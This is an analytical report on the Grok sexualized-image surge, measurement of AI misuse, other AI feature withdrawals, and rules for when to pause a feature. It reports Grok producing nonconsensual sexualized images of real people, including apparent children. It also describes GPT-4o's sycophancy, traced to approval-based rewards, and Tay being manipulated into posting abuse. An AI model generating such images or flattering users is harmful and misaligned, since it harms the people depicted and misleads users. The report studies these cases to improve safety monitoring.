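The Grok app and website remained more permissive than Grok on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), published on January 20, found that they could produce far more explicit images. xAI had promised to block pictures of real people in revealing clothing in the app too, in places where such pictures were illegal. But *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that American users could still make these pictures in the app after the announcement.

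### What regulators did

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia blocked it a day later. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that the Philippines followed, then lifted its ban on January 21 after xAI agreed to change the product there. California's attorney general announced an investigation on January 14.

Two European investigations are still open almost a year later. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5, demanded an explanation by January 9 (RTTNews, *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*), and opened a formal case on January 12. In February, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), it decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction and announced that its staff would test Grok on X using their own accounts. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*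 (2026), last updated on October 14, narrows the case to illegal content and contains no provisional finding.

The European Commission opened its case on January 26 to establish whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The case was still pending on December 3, 2026, when Vergnolle wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. A European ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week.

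### Why the counts differ

Several groups measured the surge during it or soon afterwards. For the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (*Grok Unleashed*, 2026) collected 20,000 images on January 2 and had a Google model describe them. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked some of the results by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analyzed one day of Grok's posts, as reported in The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

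| Who counted | Period | What counted | Share of images | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% | No total |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% | 3 million of 4.6 million |
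| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours on January 5 and 6 | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 85% | 6,700 an hour |

The Center's total is 1.2 million higher than the Times's, but its two extra days explain little of the gap. If 65% of the Times's 4.4 million images were sexualized, as in the Center's sample, the total would already be almost 2.9 million. Sampling error explains even less, because it is only about 0.7 percentage points for a random sample of 20,000. Most of the gap must come from what each group counted as a sexualized image. The Center included men and counted anyone in swimwear or underwear. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with minimal attire showed women. Those images made up 43% of the whole sample, very close to the Times's 41%.

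Oh's figures are harder to reconcile with the others because she found the highest share but the lowest daily total. Her 6,700 images an hour come to about 160,000 a day, compared with 200,000 for the Times and 273,000 for the Center. If her 85% share applies to the day she studied, Grok posted only about 7,900 images an hour that day, while the Times's average was about 20,000. Either that day was quieter than most or her collection missed many images. Her comparison with other sites holds in both cases, because the five other leading sites for undressing pictures averaged only 79 new ones an hour.

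The estimate for children is much less precise. The Center found 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children and scaled them up to 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error. Bouchaud examined images by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire in a sample of the same size. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000. The periods and definitions differ, so the gap doesn't show that either estimate is wrong.

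None of these counts measured consent, and some of the people in the pictures had asked for them. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the replies calling on Grok were to someone else's post, but that figure includes replies from people who only wanted Grok to check a fact. The counts also leave out everything people made privately in the app.

### What continued after the restrictions

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, later measured a narrower kind of misuse. The researchers sampled Grok's public replies at random times between February 19 and March 27, 2026, and collected about 2 million conversations, including 51,477 in which Grok had made an image. They used an AI model to find conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate picture of a real person and Grok supplied it. The model flagged 2,643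 of the 50,041 conversations whose images were still available, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those cases lowers the share to 2.94%.

The drop from 65% to 3% doesn't show how much the restrictions reduced misuse, because the counts measured different things. The January counts included any picture of someone in a bikini, whatever the user had asked for, while the Delft count required an explicit request and counted conversations instead of images. X had also limited image-making to subscribers in January, so the people making requests had probably changed along with the safeguards. The percentages also don't measure volume. If Grok was making far fewer images by March, the harm had fallen by more than they suggest.

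The 3% may also be too low. Images were missing from 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X or the users deleted them. If all of those conversations were abuse, the share would be 5.8%. Fontana and colleagues argue that their model missed few cases, because it caught about 98% of them in a test on 200 conversations. But half of those 200 came from the flagged group, which made up only about one in 19 conversations in the full set. The test result is consistent with one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations. If 1% of all the unflagged conversations were missed cases, there would be about 470 more, and the share would be 4%. One case is far too few for a good estimate, but it shows how much the total depends on the conversations nobody reviewed.

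AI Forensics made a fairer comparison by repeating its own measurement. It found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by January 13 and 14. Most of that drop came before X announced its second set of restrictions. Either X had already begun to apply them, or the paywall had driven away the people making these requests.

The restrictions didn't end the misuse. Fontana and colleagues found cases throughout the 37 days, peaking at slightly over 6% of the day's image conversations. Only 839 users produced the confirmed cases, and the nine most active produced a fifth of those cases. X could have prevented many of these pictures by acting against a few accounts, much as the French insurer did with extreme buprenorphine users. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026)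 reported that explicit images were still on Grok's platform, though failing to remove old pictures is a different failure from allowing new ones.

### How soon an alarm would have sounded

The published totals are enough to estimate how quickly a sequential test would have detected the surge. The table below uses the earlier example's test for a doubling, which raises the alarm when the data are 20 times as probable under a doubling as under no change. Nobody measured what share of Grok's images were sexualized before December 31, so the calculation assumes that the share stayed the same and only the number of images grew.

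| What the company counts | Per minute, December 22 to 30 | Per minute, December 31 to January 8 | Alarm if cases are independent | Alarm if counts are 100 times as variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualized images of women (41% of images) | 9.9 | 139 | 2 seconds | 3.5 minutes |
| Intimate images under the Delft definition (3%) | 0.7 | 10 | 28 seconds | 47 minutes |
| Sexualized images that appear to show children (0.5%) | 0.12 | 1.7 | 3 minutes | 4.7 hours |

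The last column matters more than the one before it because the cases were not independent. Thousands of people were copying one another, so the variance of the counts could easily have been many times their average. Dividing the logarithm of the test's ratio by 100 is a crude but severe correction for this extra variance.

These rates are averages over nine days, and the rate in the first hour was surely lower. If sexualized images of women had only doubled in that hour, from about 590 to 1,180, and the counts were 50 times as variable as counts of independent cases, the alarm would have come after about 40 minutes. The assumption about the earlier share has little effect on the first row, because 1.8 million would be almost six times the earlier count even if every image Grok posted in the previous nine days had been sexualized.

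If the share of sexualized images really was the same before and after, a test of misuse per image would have missed all this, even as the number of victims multiplied. A company that tested only the rate would also have needed a fixed limit on the acceptable share. Checking such a limit requires very little data. Suppose the company had decided to tolerate 1 sexualized image of a woman in 100, and one employee had judged a random image every minute. At the Times's 41%, the employee would have found the third such image after about seven minutes on average. At the tolerated rate, the first seven images would include three by chance only about once in 30,000 attempts.

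The company would also have needed a way to recognize the pictures. Its existing filters may not have provided one, but the Times and AI Forensics were able to use general-purpose AI models. Errors of a few percent make little difference when nearly half the images are the kind being looked for.

### Was the delay in detecting or in deciding?

Eight days passed between Musk's post and the paywall, and another six before X announced the broader restrictions. If an alarm could have sounded within hours, the company may have spent the rest of that time deciding what to do, but this inference assumes that the surge was measurable and that people at the company knew about it, regarded it as misuse, and could have stopped it sooner.

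Outsiders showed that the surge could be measured. Reuters did it in ten minutes without special access. Bouchaud collected the data on January 2, and AI Forensics published the results on January 5, three days before the paywall. X and xAI had all the same posts, along with the requests and account records behind them.

What the company knew is less certain. X's head of product announced record engagement on January 6, and Musk wrote that month that xAI was adding computers to cope with heavy use of Grok. The company was evidently watching its traffic, but this doesn't show that anyone was counting abuse. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and that three senior employees responsible for safety and model behavior announced in early December that they were leaving. X's filters for child abuse material mostly matched known images,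 so they would not automatically detect a newly altered one. Staff on X's safety teams had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI.

User reports don't settle the matter either. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that she and her friends had reported altered pictures of her and received no reply. When she reported another post by one of the users responsible, X answered that it broke no rules. The company may have had thousands of such reports without anyone counting them. In PBS News' *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, also says that she complained and that Grok kept producing explicit images of her. In the same program, Riana Pfefferkorn, who had questioned the figures on AI-generated abuse material, said that she could not see into Grok's internal safety systems.

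The safety team's statement on January 3 responded to complaints about this misuse, so X knew about it by then. X may have been unaware of the misuse for up to three days, but at least five days of the delay had some other cause. At the Times's average rate, Grok posted about a million sexualized images of women in those five days. X may not have known the scale on January 3, but counting the images would have taken only hours.

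The weakest assumption is that the company saw most of these pictures as misuse. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a deliberate move towards sexual content during 2025, when Musk was pressing staff to get people to spend more time with Grok. From spring 2025, one worker often saw requests to undress people, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* cites a former employee who said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. These accounts come largely from anonymous sources, and xAI didn't answer the Post's questions. If they are right, a better alarm would have detected behavior that the company had chosen to allow months before the surge.

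Musk's statements are consistent with this reading but do not prove it. He said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that Grok would refuse illegal requests. The outside counts included children in swimwear, so his statement and those counts could both be true. He blamed any unexpected results on people hacking Grok's prompts, and said the company fixed such bugs immediately.

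The paywall shows that X could cut the number of images quickly once it chose to. A more precise restriction may have been harder to build. The Washington Times found that the edit button still worked for free users on January 15, which suggests that X either didn't know every route to the feature or hadn't finished closing them. So some of the delay after January 8 may have been engineering work. But that is a weak excuse for the first eight days, because X could have switched off image generation on the network while its engineers worked on something better.

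Internal records would settle most of this, especially any dashboard or message from December 31 to January 3 that mentioned sexualized images. X replied to Ofcom's first questions by the January 9 deadline, and within days someone asked Ofcom for the reply under freedom-of-information law. Ofcom has since used its formal powers to gather what it calls an extensive amount of information, and it plans another update before the end of 2026.

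## Other AI features withdrawn soon after launch

Several companies have withdrawn AI features much faster than X restricted Grok, in one case a day after launch. Their public statements contain almost no counts of misuse, so it is unclear whether they acted quickly because they were measuring it well.

The table compares nine cases. Misuse was the main problem in four of them: Tay, Sora, Grok and Google Earth. In the other five, the system itself misbehaved, or people objected to what the company had designed it to do. A company marked "none known" may have had an internal measure that it didn't disclose.

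| Feature and problem | Launch | First public sign | First action | Full withdrawal | Internal measure that triggered action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay: users got it to post abuse | March 23, 2016 | Same day, from Twitter users | Taken offline within a day | Same | None known | Microsoft apologized and did not relaunch it |
| ChatGPT browsing: could copy whole web pages | May 2023 | Within weeks, from users | Switched off July 3, 2023 | Same | None known | Returned in September 2023 |
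| Gemini's images of people: historically false pictures | February 2024 | By February 21, from users | Promise of improvements | February 22 | None known | Returned after about six months |
| GPT-4o update: model flattered and validated users | April 24–25, 2025 | Within days, from users | Prompt change, April 27 | April 28–29 | Partly: usage, internal signals and user feedback | New tests before launches |
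| ChatGPT's searchable chats: accidental exposure | 2025 | Chats in search results, found by users, a magazine and a privacy advocate | Option removed July 31, 2025 | Same | None known | OpenAI asked search engines to drop the chats |
| Sora: disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. | September 30, 2025 | Within weeks, from King's family | Pause on his likeness, October 16 | None for misuse | None known | App closed in March 2026 |
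| Grok image editing: sexualized pictures | Web button around December 25, 2025 | Within days, from users and journalists | Paywall, January 8, 2026 | None | None known | Further restrictions; European investigations still open |
| Meta's Muse Image: use of Instagram accounts without consent | July 7, 2026 | By July 8, from users, then actors and their union | Removed July 10 | Same | None known | The image model itself stayed |
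| Google Earth image tool: fake satellite pictures | July 30, 2026 | Same day, from investigators and journalists | Removed July 31 | Same | None known | Google promised stronger safeguards |

### Meta's use of Instagram accounts

Meta released Muse Image, its first image-generation model, in its Meta AI chatbot on July 7, 2026. Users could mention a public Instagram account in a request, and the model would use that account's photos as a reference. TheWrap's *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* reports that Meta included every public profile whose owner was over 18. Owners who didn't want this had to find a setting and turn it off.

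The feature drew objections almost immediately. Instagram users and several news outlets published instructions for opting out. The consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). On July 9 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members and other users to opt out. Meta removed the feature the next day and said it had "missed the mark", according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026).

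Measured misuse does not seem to have played a part in the withdrawal. Meta mentioned only "feedback" in its statement. *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (Veiga, 2026) describes a flurry of social media posts and the union's appeal, but gives no number of images made, people depicted or complaints received. The OECD's incident entry dated July 8, *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), refers to "privacy violations", but its summary is AI-generated and describes how the feature worked rather than what happened to anyone in particular. SAG-AFTRA objected that the feature encouraged people to make digital replicas of others without consent. That was a reasonable fear, but the union offered no evidence of how many people had done so in three days.

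A misuse monitor would probably have missed the problem, because the critics objected to permitted use. Someone who made a harmless picture of a stranger was using the feature as Meta had designed it. Complaints from the people depicted might not have helped either. TheWrap and Axios both report that account holders received no notice when someone used their photos, but Android Authority reports that Meta had said it would notify them. If they received no notice, most of them had no way to know there was anything to complain about.

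Meta's users named the account they wanted to draw on, so Meta could have counted how often people chose a stranger's account. The company that runs the photo editor in the earlier examples often can't tell who is in a picture, because the editor accepts any upload. Meta could also have asked a sample of account holders before the launch how they felt about strangers drawing on their accounts. By surveying 200 randomly chosen people, it could have estimated, to within about 7 percentage points, the share who objected.

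Opt-outs would have been easier to count but harder to interpret. A union appeal or a newspaper guide can increase them quickly, even if nobody has misused a photo. They still measure how many people dislike the arrangement enough to change a setting. For a feature whose main fault is a lack of consent, that may be more relevant than a misuse rate.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT too agreeable, is the best documented of the nine cases. The problem was a fault in the model's behavior rather than misuse, but OpenAI explained what it had measured before the launch and why those measurements didn't reveal it.

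OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff then spent two days watching early use, internal signals and users' feedback. By Sunday they had concluded that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

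The update had passed several kinds of checks. OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as math and coding, and experts tried the model by hand. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

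None of these checks measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, but that research wasn't part of its launch process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favorable numbers and launched it.

Those numbers were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had added the same ratings to the rewards used in training. A model that had learned to please people would therefore tend to do well in the test, whether or not its answers were good for them.

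OpenAI initially thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have combined to cause the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, testing each change separately would not have been enough, even with a good measure.

A suitable measure would not have needed much data. Suppose 10% of the old model's replies were too flattering and the update raised this to 20%. Judging 200 replies from each version would detect the difference about 80% of the time. A few people could do this in an afternoon, but only if somebody had decided to look for flattery.

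A small test can miss an increase in rare misuse. Suppose the photo editor's company wants to loosen the editor's filters and tries the change on 1% of users for two weeks. Reviewers normally confirm 2 cases a day of sexual images of real people across the whole assistant, so they would expect 0.28 cases in the test group. If the looser filters tripled misuse, they would expect 0.84 cases, and there would be a 43% chance of seeing none. Testing the change on a random half of users would produce 50 times as many cases, but it would also harm that many more people if the filters were too loose.

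Approval ratings can also mislead a company about misuse. If a change lets a user undress a classmate in an image, the user may give the result a thumbs-up, but the classmate can't rate it. That thumbs-up would raise the average rating only slightly, but it would count in favor of the change.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block launches over behavior problems, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. This is a sensible response, but it is hard to know how many good updates it would block. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had said that most of them felt slightly off, the same remark about the April 2025 update was a weak warning. OpenAI's account doesn't include how many of the updates drew that remark.

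OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. Outsiders who track harm need to know when a product changes so they can compare reports from before and after. The company promised to announce even subtle updates from then on and to list their known limitations.

### Google Earth's fake satellite pictures

Google added image generation to Google Earth on July 30, 2026. Users could zoom in on a real place and describe how they wanted it to look. *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026) suggested using the tool for history lessons and real estate plans. Google released it to web users worldwide on the first day, without a limited launch in which a small group might have revealed the problem.

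Journalists and researchers often use Google Earth to check whether a picture of a war or disaster is real. Henk van Ess, a Dutch researcher who does this work, was among the first to try its new AI image tool. He asked for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026). NPR's reporters made an image of a flooded US Capitol. According to The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch*, BBC Verify made images of Russian tanks in Kyiv, and the news agency AFP made images of explosions in Paris.

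Google at first defended the tool, saying on Thursday that it blocked images on harmful topics and marked every picture with a hidden watermark. On Friday it withdrew the tool because people were sharing screenshots of pictures that seemed to break its rules. *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) notes that the company gave no further details of the violations. Google gave Fortune (2026) much the same explanation.

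Van Ess's four requests are good evidence about the tool's filter, though not about how many people misused the tool. If the filter had stopped nine out of ten such requests, the chance of all four succeeding would have been about 1 in 10,000. The other testers' pictures are weaker evidence, because people who publish a striking fake may not mention the requests that failed.

Four requests would also have been enough to reveal the problem before the launch. Evan Hill, who investigates visual evidence at The Washington Post, publicly wondered whether Google had tried to break the tool internally. Perhaps it had, but gave other considerations more weight than the testers' warnings, as happened with GPT-4o. In either case, a tester could have found the problem in a few minutes, sooner than better monitoring after launch would have.

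There was little evidence of actual harm when Google acted. Most of the fakes that drew attention came from people who were openly demonstrating the danger. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) quotes a popular X account as saying that the tool had done "immediate, catastrophic damage" to the credibility of satellite imagery, but nobody could have measured such damage within a day.

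The danger was real, though, because Iranian media had already carried fake satellite images of a damaged American base in Bahrain earlier in 2026, during the war with Iran. According to NPR, the images appeared to combine Google Earth imagery with Google's AI. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that the new tool streamlined the process and would probably lead to more fakes. Since people could already make such fakes without the tool, withdrawing it made them less convenient to produce but did not prevent them.

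Google argued that the pictures never appeared in the main version of Google Earth and that all carried the watermark. The Next Web objected that a watermark helps only if somebody thinks to check for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* made the more basic criticism that the tool's whole purpose was to make realistic pictures of places as they are not. On that view, stronger filters could block images of bomb craters and nuclear plants but could never catch every misleading picture. A fake warehouse in the right place may matter more to an investigator than an obvious fake like a toppled Eiffel Tower.

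### Earlier withdrawals

Tay is the clearest example of misuse in the table. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and the company took it offline within a day. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a small group that had found a weakness its testers had missed. The misuse was easy to detect because Tay posted its answers publicly. If Tay had been a private assistant, users could have produced the same messages without an outcry, though far fewer people would have seen them.

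In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini chatbot drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google first said it was working on an immediate improvement, then stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and admitted it had "got it wrong", as Futurism's *Has Google really done its homework?* recounts. Google expected to restore the feature within a few weeks, according to Tom's Hardware, but took about six months. When the feature returned, Google ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, depictions of minors, and excessively violent or sexual scenes, CBS News reported. Those limits address possible misuse more than the historical errors.

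A ChatGPT feature let people who shared a conversation choose to make it visible to search engines. Outsiders found more than 4,500 of these conversations in search results, some of them about mental health or confidential business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just pulled a controversial ChatGPT feature*. The count doesn't show how many people had shared a chat by mistake, since some must have wanted readers. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the feature created "too many opportunities" for accidental sharing, as quoted in Digital Watch's *OpenAI pulls searchable chats from ChatGPT*. His judgment was about the design and didn't depend on an error rate. Staff could have estimated the error rate by asking a random sample of users whether they knew their chats were public.

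Browsing in ChatGPT was a milder case. OpenAI switched it off in July 2023 after learning that it could reproduce the full text of a web page on request, which helped some users get around paywalls. Users got what they asked for and publishers lost out, so a user satisfaction survey would again not have revealed the problem.

Sora, OpenAI's video app, is only a partial case for the table. In October 2025, OpenAI stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his family objected to disrespectful ones, and left the rest of the app available. OpenAI closed the app in March 2026, but this is not good evidence of a response to misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists the closure among three major product reversals in one week, alongside the collapse of a planned $1 billion investment from Disney.

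### A withdrawal ordered by a government

The US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, 2026, and the models returned on July 1, according to an October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare on the government's new controls over AI models.

The Anthropic case is not in the table because the time between launch and withdrawal depended on when officials acted. For Google Earth, that time includes how long the company took to notice a problem and decide what to do. Similarly, the 19 days before Anthropic's models returned show how long the restriction lasted, which may differ from how long it takes to fix a fault.

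An outside order can stop a company from knowingly leaving a misused feature running, which monitoring can't do. But export controls remove an entire model, including its harmless uses, whereas Meta removed one way of making pictures and OpenAI blocked one man's likeness. Officials also usually lack the developer's logs, so they are less able to tell a surge in misuse from a surge in publicity.

### What a list of withdrawals leaves out

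In eight of the nine cases, no internal measure is known to have prompted the company's action. This doesn't show that internal monitoring of AI features is ineffective, because the record contains only withdrawals the public heard about, and good monitoring would keep many problems out of it.

Public withdrawals don't show how often companies catch misuse surges themselves. Suppose 100 AI features launched in a year each lead to a surge in misuse. The companies notice and fix 60 of the surges without an announcement, leave 30 features running, and withdraw 10 after a public outcry. The public withdrawals would then be ten cases, all discovered by outsiders, even though internal monitoring caught most of the surges. The public record would contain the same ten cases if the companies had fixed none of the surges quietly and left 90 features running.

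A few unannounced fixes become known. Anthropic's changes to its safeguards after it let Claude operate a computer, for example, are public only because the company mentioned them in a research paper. Features that stay available despite misuse are even harder to find. Nobody keeps a list of them, and the companies best placed to compile one have little reason to do so.

Problems that a company catches before launch are also missing from the record of withdrawals. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in autumn 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In March 2026 OpenAI also dropped a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT after objections from staff, advisers and investors. Neither was a withdrawal, since the public never had the product. If companies get better at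 stopping bad launches, more of the remaining withdrawals will involve faults that their tests can't detect, and the record may make the tests look worse than they are.

The delays in the table are also a poor guide to how long companies usually take to act. The table includes only features that companies acted on soon after launch, so most of the delays are bound to be short. A feature that people misused for two years before anyone acted would not appear. The delays of one day for Google Earth and three days for Meta may also be short because few people had begun to rely on the features, which made them easy to remove.

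The table also overrepresents misuse that is easy to see. Five of the nine cases involve pictures or videos, and Tay's abusive posts were public. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice, or whose stalker used a web-browsing agent, may never find out which company's product was used. These harms could be more common than fake satellite pictures and still not lead to any withdrawals.

Press roundups don't fill these gaps. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) puts Google Earth and Muse Image in the same trend as Snapchat, LinkedIn and YouTube turning against low-quality AI content. It also says that Meta's tool lasted a week, when it lasted three days. A count of withdrawals based on such articles would reflect what journalists found interesting that month and would repeat their mistakes.

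A more useful record would start from launches. Researchers could list every image, voice and browsing feature that the main companies released in a given year, then follow each one for 90 days, including those that attracted no attention. They could send each feature the same set of test requests every week. If a tool that used to produce fake images of bomb craters began to refuse those requests, the researchers would have found an unannounced fix, though they wouldn't know whether misuse had prompted it.

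The Vaccine Safety Datalink's researchers published a review of their signals, including the false ones, so outsiders could see how often an alarm was right. AI companies do not appear to publish anything comparable. Only they could supply a list of their internal alarms, with the date of each and what staff did about it. Such a list would show whether companies catch most surges themselves or leave many of them alone.

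## When to restrict, roll back or withdraw a feature

When an alarm suggests a surge in misuse, a company rarely knows enough to decide the feature's future. It can investigate immediately, restrict or pause the feature in the meantime, and make a permanent decision once it has better evidence. It should require stronger evidence for actions that would do more harm if mistaken. Withdrawal therefore needs more evidence than an investigation, which wastes only an afternoon of staff time if it proves needless, because withdrawing a feature by mistake permanently removes a useful tool.

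Every alarm is therefore worth investigating. For the photo editor, staff would read the cases, check whether one person is behind several of them, and look at the negative controls. This could take days, and the company has to decide whether to leave the editor running until they finish.

### When to pause

Let p be the probability that the surge is real, H the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the pause to legitimate users and the company. On average, the pause prevents harm worth p × H. It is worthwhile if that is more than C, or in other words if:

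p > C / H

The chance that an alarm is right depends on how common surges are, so far more than 5% of alarms can be false even when the test has a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose 5% of launches cause a surge, and the test detects 90% of surges and has a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 launches, 50 cause a surge, and 45 of those set off the alarm. The other 950 cause no surge, but on average 47.5 of them set off the alarm anyway. So 45 of 92.5 alarms are real, or about 49%.

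If a pause would prevent ten times as much harm as it causes, the company should pause whenever p is above 10%, and 49% is well above that. If it would prevent only 1.5 times as much, p would have to be above 67%, so a pause is not justified.

The 49% figure depends heavily on the assumptions. It would be 15% if only 1% of launches caused a surge, and 82% if 20% did. Systematic error would also lower it, to 21% at the 18% false-alarm rate that Schuemie and colleagues measured for MaxSPRT without calibration. The equivalent figure for the Vaccine Safety Datalink's signals was 10%. A company can estimate its own figure only if it records every alarm and what caused it.

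The counts also provide more information than the alarm alone. After three days, the photo editor's 14 cases were 41 times as probable if misuse had doubled as if it had not changed. If the probability of a surge was 5% beforehand (odds of 1 to 19), these cases raise it to 68% (odds of about 2.1 to 1). That is just above the 67% needed in the less favorable case, though the calculation assumes that any surge would be a doubling.

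### Comparing harm with cost

A company can use the rule to see what trade-off a decision implies, though the rule doesn't measure how harmful a doctored picture is. Suppose the editor receives 100,000 requests a day, and confirmed sexual images of real people have risen from 2 to 6 a day. If the surge is real, a three-day pause would prevent 12 additional cases. It would also block about 300,000 edits, nearly all of them harmless. If the probability that the surge is real is 49%, the pause prevents 5.9 additional cases on average, or one for every 51,000 blocked edits. If each blocked edit takes someone a minute of extra work, that is about 850 hours for each case prevented.

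Reasonable people could disagree about whether this is worth it, and the answer depends on other facts. If reviewers confirm only one case in ten, the true loss is 85 hours per person. If half of the would-be abusers switch to another company's tool, the pause prevents half as much harm and the loss per person doubles. The length of the pause matters less, because the harm prevented and the hours lost both grow each day. But if a working jailbreak is spreading and cases double every day, each day of delay allows more harm than the one before.

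Some people would reject this arithmetic because the victims of the pictures get none of the benefits of the edits. On that view, saving other people a minute each can't justify exposing someone to sexual abuse, however many people benefit. A company that agrees can set a fixed limit on such misuse and pause the editor when misuse exceeds it, regardless of the editor's benefits. It would still need to decide how sure it must be that misuse is over the limit before pausing the editor.

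### A filter instead of a pause

There are often alternatives to pausing a feature. Suppose engineers can quickly add a filter that blocks edits to people's clothing. It would prevent 70% of the harm, with only 10% of the loss caused by a pause, because people could still crop photos and adjust the lighting. If a pause would prevent an expected harm of pH and cause a loss of C, its net benefit is pH − C, and the filter's is 0.7pH − 0.1C. The filter is better than nothing if pH is more than one seventh of C, and the pause is better than the filter only if pH is more than three times C.

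With p at 49%, the net benefits are as follows, in multiples of the cost of a pause:

| Harm a pause would prevent, relative to its cost | Filter | Pause | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times | −0.03 | −0.90 | Neither |
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | −0.27 | Filter |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3.9 | Pause |

The filter is the best choice when the harm is between about 0.3 and 6 times the cost. When the harm is ten times the cost, the pause is only slightly better, and the filter would be the best choice if p were 21% instead of 49%.

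However, the 70% is a guess until the company has tested the filter on real requests, and people will start rewording their requests to get around it as soon as it appears. If the filter prevented only 40% of the harm, its net benefit in the last row would fall to 1.8, less than half that of the pause. When the harm is large, the company could pause the editor until the filter has passed its tests, then reopen it with the filter in place.

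Other restrictions are narrower still, and the right one depends on what staff find:

| What staff find | First response | Reason to go further |
|---|---|---|
| A few accounts produce most of the cases | Suspend those accounts | Similar requests arrive from new accounts |
| New accounts produce most of the cases | Make new users wait before they can edit pictures of people | Older accounts begin to do the same |
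| One kind of request gets past the safeguards | Filter that kind of request | The random sample shows that people have reworded it |
| A recent update weakened the safeguards | Roll back to the earlier version | Misuse stays high after the rollback |
| Many accounts succeed with many kinds of request | Pause the editor | No available fix brings misuse below the company's limit |

A restriction should address the cause of the misuse. Grok's paywall sharply reduced the number of images, but being willing to pay has little to do with respecting other people's consent.

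### Deciding for good

A provisional measure needs an end date. Without one, a pause can turn into a withdrawal that nobody decided on, or a weak filter can stay in place because the alerts have stopped. The pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine ended after ten days, when regulators decided to resume its use with a new warning.

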